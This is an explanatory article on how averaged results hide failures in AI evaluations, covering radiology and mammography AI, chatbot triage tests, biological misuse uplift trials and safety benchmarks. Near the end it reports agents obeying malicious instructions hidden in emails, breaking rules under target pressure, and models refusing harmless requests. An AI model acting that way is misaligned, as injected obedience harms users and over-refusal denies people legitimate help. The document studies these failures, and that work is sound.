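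In colonoscopy, too, results differ on whether AI helps weaker or stronger doctors more. In the newsletter article *The Average Is Nobody's Result*, Floyd (2026) examined the abstracts of 255 papers on AI that helps doctors spot precancerous growths in the bowel. Only 21 gave separate results for different groups of doctors. Seven of these found a larger effect among weaker doctors, and four among stronger ones. In a Spanish trial, for example, weaker doctors found growths in 52.1% of patients when using AI and 45.5% without it, while stronger doctors showed no clear change. In a trial in Hong Kong and mainland China, experts gained 9.5 points and non-experts 5.4.

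What did predict the effect on the radiologists was how accurate the AI was on the case in front of them.

| Error in the AI's probability | Change in the radiologist's accuracy (points of error removed) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The AI was off by more than 80 points in fewer than one in 400 estimates, so even a loss of 16.8 points there hardly affects the average. All of those errors were overestimates, in which the AI rated as nearly certain something the specialists thought was absent. Smaller overestimates also did more harm than smaller underestimates. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error shrank by 2.7. Perhaps radiologists already tend to overestimate these probabilities, so a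 low figure moves their estimates in the right direction even when it is wrong.

More accurate AI predictions were associated with better results for eight of the 15 findings, including an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, but with worse results for bacterial pneumonia and one related finding. Yu and colleagues warn against interpreting these associations as causal, because they did not randomize where the AI would be wrong. The X-rays that an AI gets wrong probably differ from the rest in ways that also affect radiologists.

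### Why an accurate AI didn't help on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that Yu and colleagues analysed, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Its latest version covers 227 radiologists and focuses on two broad findings chosen in advance: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

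The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%.

The near-zero average combined gains and losses. AI assistance improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and lowered it when the AI was unsure and gave an intermediate probability. It also improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure on their own, and lowered it when they were confident that nothing was there. This second result is less certain, because the unaided readings were used both to group the cases and as the baseline, so regression to the mean could explain part of it. Grouping cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem.

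Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of a finding, then notices a shadow that is twice as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 67%. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence of equal strength doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

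Giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of its value, but double counting can lead to a worse decision than no advice would. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most patients would be best served if either the AI or a radiologist made the diagnosis alone, depending on what the AI predicted, and that few would be best served by a radiologist who sees the prediction. These estimates are for an AI system published in 2019 and radiologists with little training in using it. A newer system might be unsure less often. The researchers also estimate that assistance would be worthwhile for many more patients if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

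### A screening trial where the average mostly held

AI did better in routine breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI first assessed the mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and helped them detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore compares two ways of organising the work, and doesn't measure how AI changes an individual radiologist's judgement.

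The sensitivity of mammography was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity improved consistently across age groups and levels of breast density. It improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hall (2026) gives the figures for extremely dense breasts, in which cancers are harder to see, in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Allegretto gives the figures for in-situ cancers in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

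| Sensitivity | Standard screening | Screening with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 73.8% | 80.5% | +6.7 points |
| Women with extremely dense breasts | 60.0% | 71.1% | +11.1 points |
| In-situ cancers | 91.8% | 90.7% | −1.1 points |

Sensitivity rose in every age and density group, as it did on average, and the women whose mammograms are hardest to read seem to have gained the most. The one-point fall for in-situ cancers is too small to suggest harm. Sensitivity is also a poor measure for these cancers, because researchers only learn of a missed cancer if somebody diagnoses it before the next screening, and in-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms.

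Sensitivity rose overall with AI, but the trial did not clearly show a reduction in its main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers diagnosed after a screening that didn't detect them and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The result does meet the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse.

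These rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the 80 or so extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for years, and finding them early may or may not have helped the women.

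Aggressive cancers that appear between screenings are the dangerous subgroup here. Hall writes that AI "preferentially reduced biologically aggressive interval cancers", based on 43 cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without it. The difference is encouraging, but if AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance more than one time in ten.

A more direct check would separate the mammograms by the AI's risk rating. When the AI rates a mammogram as low risk, only one radiologist may read it, so there may be no second reader to catch a cancer that the AI has underrated. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to run the same AI on the comparison group's mammograms and compare radiologists' performance on low-risk and high-risk ones. The trial also covered only one AI system, one make of mammography equipment and one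 round of screening at four Swedish sites, so the results could differ elsewhere. For a screening programme like those at the four sites, though, the average is a reasonable guide. The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

### Chatbots and the urgency of a case

People also ask chatbots whether they need a doctor and how soon, so results can be divided by urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the half of the cases for which three physicians had agreed on a single correct level. "Too low" means that the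 chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (*under-triage*).

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |
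| **All** | **480** | **66.2%** | **9.0%** | **24.8%** |

Only 9% of answers were too low, but more than half of those about emergencies were. Such errors would affect the overall score even less under a realistic mix of questions. Emergencies made up 13% of these answers. If they made up 2% of what people ask, a chatbot that got every emergency wrong would score only one percentage point lower overall than one that got half of them right.

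The overall score also depends on which cases are counted. In the other 30 cases, either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable, and the chatbot was right 96% of the time. Including them raises its overall accuracy from 66% to 81%, although its answers about emergencies are the same.

The 51.6% figure is itself an average over only two emergencies. For a worsening asthma attack, 28 of 32 answers (88%) were too low. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 of 32 were too low. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those answers. Across all six emergencies, the error rate was 17% (33 of 192). Both averages are far below the 88% for asthma. But all the asthma answers concern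 versions of one patient, so they can't establish how the chatbot would handle asthma attacks in general.

Giving the chatbot test results and vital signs also had opposite effects in different cases. It made answers more accurate overall, and for patients who could safely stay at home it raised accuracy from 4.7% to 65.6%. But all five errors on ketoacidosis came in the versions that included this information, and in some of those answers the chatbot cited normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring.

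Another safeguard, a notice about crisis support, was just as uneven. It appeared in 41 of 224 conversations across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 conversations that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added test results and vital signs. It never appeared for two other patients who had identified a method.

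### How the test itself changes the errors

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The chatbot had to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. In some runs they replaced the original prompt with a message that gave the same medical facts as a patient might write them.

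| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Too low, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but the error rate on emergencies tripled. The four emergency cases were the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day. The four-level scale has nothing between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the AI models that graded the answers put same-day advice in the less urgent level. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient should check or report, and a single-message test leaves no chance to follow up.

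Free text can also make models look better. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer by letter, but recommended emergency care in every run when they could answer freely. The other two models were right every time in both formats. An evaluator who tried only one format could report a large failure or none at all for the same model and patient.

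Some of the recorded errors are differences of medical opinion, though telling someone with a severe asthma attack to wait two days is still wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review a sample of free-text answers, chosen to include many that the graders disagreed on. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe. In a follow-up on 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the test's accepted range only six times.

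Tools for professionals may err in the other direction. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports such caution in a system that physicians use to support clinical decisions. This caution can still do harm if it sends people who could stay at home to crowded emergency departments. In an overall accuracy score, that error would count the same as a missed emergency.

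All three triage evaluations tested software alone, whereas the radiology studies measured people using it. The triage error rates therefore don't measure how many patients would be harmed. Someone having an asthma attack may go to hospital whatever a chatbot recommends, and someone else may go only because of its advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is how such tools perform in real triage, where clinicians currently do better.

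## Misuse trials: what an overall result says about each step

Misuse uplift trials address the worry that AI will give good advice to someone planning an attack. Researchers give volunteers a task that stands in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan or doing safe laboratory work that needs similar skills, and measure how much AI helps them.

Companies use the results of misuse trials when they decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial of whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work and its result wasn't statistically significant, but Reflection still used it when assessing the risk of releasing Beam.

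*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, found material uplift only in the radiological domain, and the developers added safeguards there before wider release. Under the study's rule, a clear enough improvement on any one measure, such as the accuracy of a single stage of the plan, counts as material uplift, so an average over all the stages can't hide a gain at one of them. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that evaluators must test each domain separately, since an average over the four could have hidden the one that needed safeguards.

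### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written plans can't show whether a novice could carry them out. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of hands-on work, with 153 novices, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks they spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Massachusetts, with goals but no instructions for reaching them.

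All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The five tasks were a warm-up, three core tasks that together model building a virus, and an extension. One core task was cell culture, which means keeping cells healthy and growing outside the body. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard for success without knowing which group it came from.

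Before the trial began, the researchers chose success on all three core tasks as their main outcome. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that someone who fails at any one of them can't build a virus from start to finish.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
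| Second core task | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.759** |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had planned to test only for improvement, so each p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Testing for harm as well would roughly double the p-value of 0.059 for cell culture.

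The main outcome depends on very few people. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The evidence that AI helped is strongest for cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). This last comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because it leaves out people who quit or missed sessions after learning which group they were in.

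Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of the second core task. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead at the start tends to stay ahead. This makes 21 out of 22 weaker evidence that AI helped than it would be if the steps were independent. To account for this, the researchers modelled how far each person got on each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

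The participants' chats suggest why AI helped more with some tasks than others. For cell culture, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions. On the second core task, they often got important details wrong, so participants with AI asked for materials sooner but took about as long as those without it to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

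The researchers had also planned to test whether AI's effect depended on people's biology experience, AI experience or nonverbal reasoning. They found no sign that it did, but they could test this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The estimates are also imprecise, so for each standard deviation of extra biology experience, the odds ratio for AI's effect could have shrunk by two-thirds or grown by a third.

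### How success at several steps combines

A trial can find gains on single tasks without finding any on the whole sequence, because the chance of completing a sequence is a product. If the steps are independent,

chance of completing all the steps = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where each p is the chance of succeeding at one step. Suppose that novices succeed at two steps half the time and at a third step 10% of the time. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% of them complete all three. If AI raises success on the first step to 80%, full success rises only to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4%.

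AI makes success 1.6 times as likely in both cases, but it raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on the first step and by 1.5 points on the whole sequence. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the gain, researchers would need about 40 people in each group for the first step and about 2,200 for the whole sequence.

Averaging the success rates of the steps doesn't solve the problem.

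| Effect of AI | Success at each step | Average over the steps | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50%, 50%, 10% | 37% | 2.5% |
| Helps with one easy step | 80%, 50%, 10% | 47% | 4% |
| Helps with the hard step | 50%, 50%, 40% | 47% | 10% |
| Makes both easy steps certain | 100%, 100%, 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Helps with one easy step, harms the hard one | 80%, 50%, 5% | 45% | 2% |

Helping with one easy step raises the average as much as helping with the hard step, but the hard step matters much more to an attacker. Even if AI made success at both easy steps certain, nine in ten novices would still fail at the hard one. In the last row, the average rises by eight points while full success falls. An evaluator who reported only the average would call this uplift, but reporting only full success would hide that AI had made part of the work much easier.

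Real steps are rarely independent. If the three core tasks in the trial were independent, multiplying their success rates would give the overall rate, which would be 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group. The actual overall rates were higher, at 6.6% and 5.2%. People who passed one task probably tended to pass the others, and nobody could attempt the third core task without first succeeding at cell culture.

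When success at different steps is correlated like this, gains on the easy steps raise the overall success rate even less. In the extreme case, anyone who can do the hardest step can also do the rest. If 10% of novices can do the hardest step, then 10% complete the sequence whether 50% or 80% pass the first, because the extra people who pass the first step all fail later.

### What the trial can and can't rule out

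Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial was too small to detect even a large relative improvement. If AI had doubled the odds of full success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a statistically significant effect.

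The result contradicts the forecasters on one measure of the effect but not on another. They expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so a gain that large is very unlikely. They also expected success to be 2.25 times as likely with AI, and the interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes their estimate. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 AI enabled many more novices to finish, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled a very low success rate.

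After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model allows for some people being more capable than others and uses partial pooling, in which the estimate for each task draws on the results of the rest. It estimates that people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a new, "typical" task of the same general kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

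For the three core tasks together, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, but the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses the AI group's better results on single tasks. Using them makes sense if AI affects all the tasks similarly, but five tasks are too few to establish how much its effect varies. The estimate for a typical task is also an average, and someone stuck on the second core task gains nothing from AI's help with cell culture.

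The trial showed no uplift on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, but AI seems to have helped modestly with individual tasks.

The most likely explanation of the data as a whole is that AI helped novices modestly, but this rests on analyses that the researchers chose afterwards or that were individually inconclusive. Too few novices finished the whole sequence for the trial to show whether AI made them less likely to finish or more than twice as likely.

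The headline result still surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, writes Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, in a post for METR. But forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift.

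### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

AI helped novices much more when they worked only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with or without access to AI models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The abstract gives the difference as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio.

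That average covers very different results. The table gives mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which people with AI didn't score higher. The difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that AI did harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had little to add because both groups received the research paper behind the task. The researchers also left out a required part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret.

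On most of the benchmarks, the best AI model alone outscored novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 0.492, experts without AI 0.325 and novices with AI 0.253. The novices may have relied on AI too little, in which case someone who used it better could gain more than the average suggests. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

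Zhang's participants and the novices in the laboratory used many of the same models, so better AI can't explain most of the difference in results. A benchmark question requires only a correct answer, but laboratory work also requires a person to carry out the steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring each stage separately, from finding information to physical work.

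An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows what measuring each stage can add. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in four.

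Most of the gap arose on the second day. All five people with AI and four of the five without it passed the first day, but only three of the five with AI and one of the four remaining without it passed the second. All four who reached the third day passed it. This doesn't show that the third day was easy, because the people who might have failed it had already dropped out. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next.

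They also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, which leaves room for AI to make a difference. The larger trial shows the danger of this advice. If almost nobody with AI can complete the procedure either, researchers learn little from the final result and need the results from the separate segments even more.

### Novices and experts

Both laboratory studies tested novices, but biosecurity researchers disagree about whether novices are the right people to test. One argument for testing them is that they vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. An argument against is that people with some training can use AI's help sooner, because they know what to ask and, as Hong and colleagues point out, are better able to recognise a wrong answer. Past attackers have also included people with advanced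 scientific training, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

Much of the disagreement is explained by the fact that the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose AI raises success on the hard step from 10% to 40% for everyone. A novice who succeeds at each of the other two steps half the time goes from 2.5% to 10% overall, a gain of 7.5 points. A trained person who succeeds at each of those steps 95% of the time goes from 9% to 36%, a gain of 27 points. Both become four times as likely to succeed, but the trained person gains 3.6 times as many percentage points. Novices would therefore account for more of the additional successes only if more than 3.6 times as many novices as trained people tried.

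Nobody knows the real numbers, and AI may not help both groups equally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that states and other well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. The review recommends reporting uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise. The trial's subgroup tests can't provide this breakdown, because even its most experienced participants were close to beginners.

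Righetti, writing for METR, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices and differ more from one another, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Researchers could partly account for the differences between experts by comparing each expert's work with AI to the same person's work without it on a similar task. Until someone runs such a trial in a laboratory, a small average effect among novices is weak evidence about skilled users.

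### The age of the models

The models in all three biology studies are now well over a year old. In the eight-week trial, participants did most of their work before GPT-5 became available in the seventh week. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined their chats and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

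Better AI advice could help more than a modest average improvement suggests. The trial's AI models often gave wrong details on the second core task, which more than four-fifths of participants failed. An improvement on that task could raise the rate of full success much more than an equal improvement in cell culture, which most people with AI already managed. But more accurate advice doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, and only another trial can measure how much it helps.

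New models come out faster than such trials can test them. Righetti says four frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, and proposes running a large trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so testing an additional model would add relatively little to the cost. Even on that schedule, companies would release some models months before anyone tested them in a laboratory. Righetti considers that tolerable only where a company can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

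## Safety benchmark scores and the failures they average away

A *safety benchmark* automatically sends a model thousands of test prompts and reports how often it responds unsafely. Anyone with access to a model can do this, while trials with volunteers take months. Like Veracode's pass rates, the score describes a model working alone, but it is still an average over different kinds of task, so it can hide failures in the same ways as the averages from trials.

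### From prompts to a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbots from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, reports an overall grade and a grade for each kind of hazard. Its first version, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and unqualified medical or legal advice. For each hazard, the benchmark has prompts meant to draw out a harmful response. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. Several AI models trained as judges decide whether each response violates the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of these decisions.

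The official test has 12,000 secret prompts in each language, and MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice. The grade compares the model's rate of violating responses with that of a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the results of two small models that anyone can download and that do well on the test.

| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
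|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all responses |

Suppose the reference system breaks the rules on 1% of the prompts for each hazard. A new model breaks them on 0.1% of the prompts for each of eleven hazards, but on 4.5% of those about suicide and self-harm. If every hazard has the same number of prompts, the model's overall rate is (11 × 0.1 + 4.5) / 12 = 0.47%. That is less than half the reference rate, so the model is graded "Very Good" overall, even though it is graded "Poor" on suicide and self-harm.

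Even a grade for one hazard is an average. AILuminate's category for specialised advice, for example, covers medicine, law, finance and elections.

The judges' accuracy can also vary by type of response. In a small pilot by Reynolds, an AI judge graded 54 responses. It agreed with Reynolds's labels 66.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on what it was judging, but it agreed on none of the responses that Reynolds had labelled a safety risk. High overall agreement can hide this failure when safety risks are rare.

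### How much each category counts

The simplest way to combine categories is to count them equally. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 an overall score of 81, which matches the plain average of its category scores of 74, 100 and 68. The next four models also score 100 in the second category, so that category raises the top five models' overall scores without separating them. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 71 instead of 81, and fifth-place GPT-5.4 Mini would score 60.5 instead of 74. These results are preliminary, but any benchmark that includes an easy category will have the same problem.

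Equal weights also don't reflect how often people ask about each subject. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a collection of real chatbot conversations.

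| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(The paper gives about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two categories, but these figures don't follow from its formula.)

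The plain average of the four refusal rates is 89.6%. Weighting the rates by real use lowers the average to 84.6%, and sexual content then accounts for 85% of the requests the model fails to refuse. A developer who followed these weights would work mainly on sexual content. But a harmful reply to someone considering suicide is much worse than an explicit story, so the weights also need to reflect severity. A self-harm failure would have to count about 820 times as much as a sexual content failure for the two categories to contribute equal expected harm. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which may be wrong because people rarely phrase a request as a test writer would.

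Few benchmarks provide the information needed for such calculations. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. A response that insults someone may then count the same as one that helps to build a weapon.

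The benchmarks also leave out many situations. The review found that 81% test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, and 68% use single exchanges, which can't show whether a model gives in after several requests. Only 34% list the risks they don't cover. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large to come from a few misclassified benchmarks.

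Weighting a score by real use can also change what it measures. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies about suicide attempts in 12.5% of cases. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. A health authority might want that estimate of total harm, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs the failure rate.

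### Refusing too much and too little

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. To detect excessive refusal, a benchmark also needs harmless requests, and its designers have to decide how many to include.

Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests but also 20% of harmless ones. A more permissive model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The table gives the share of all requests that each handles correctly.

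| Share of requests that are harmful | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 97.9% |

The cautious model ranks first only if more than 69% of the requests are harmful. The table also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, so a benchmark should report their rates separately.

Most safety benchmarks for AI agents don't measure both safety and usefulness. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and found that 24 measure only unsafe behaviour. An agent could score well on these because it is too cautious or too incompetent to do anything. Of the rest, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests directly for excessive refusal.

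### Four benchmarks, four rankings

Li and colleagues also tested whether different benchmarks rank the same models similarly. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks and took published results for the fourth:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task for its user.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, such as an email.
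- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent under pressure to meet a target will break legal or ethical rules.

The table shows how often five of the models behaved unsafely.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
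| Llama 4 Maverick | n/a | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and among the least safe on AgentDojo. Its average over the four benchmarks is about 30%, which isn't close to its result on any of them.

To measure how well the rankings agreed, Li and colleagues used *Kendall's W*. The method adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If four benchmarks rank 11 models identically, the totals run from 4 for the safest model to 44 for the least safe. If the benchmarks disagree completely, good and bad ranks offset each other and every total is close to 24. Apart from a correction for ties,

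W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal. Unrelated rankings still agree a little by luck, so with four of them W averages 1/4, or 0.25.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. The benchmarks' rankings of the models therefore agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

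This test is small, covering four of the 40 benchmarks. W is based on only 11 of the 12 models, because Llama 4 Maverick didn't complete AgentHarm. Ten of those 11 scored 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly separates them. AgentHarm used 50 tasks, so the gap between GPT-5.4 at 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 6% is a single task. Recalculating W from the published scores gives 0.15 to 0.20, depending on how one treats ties, which is still below the chance average.

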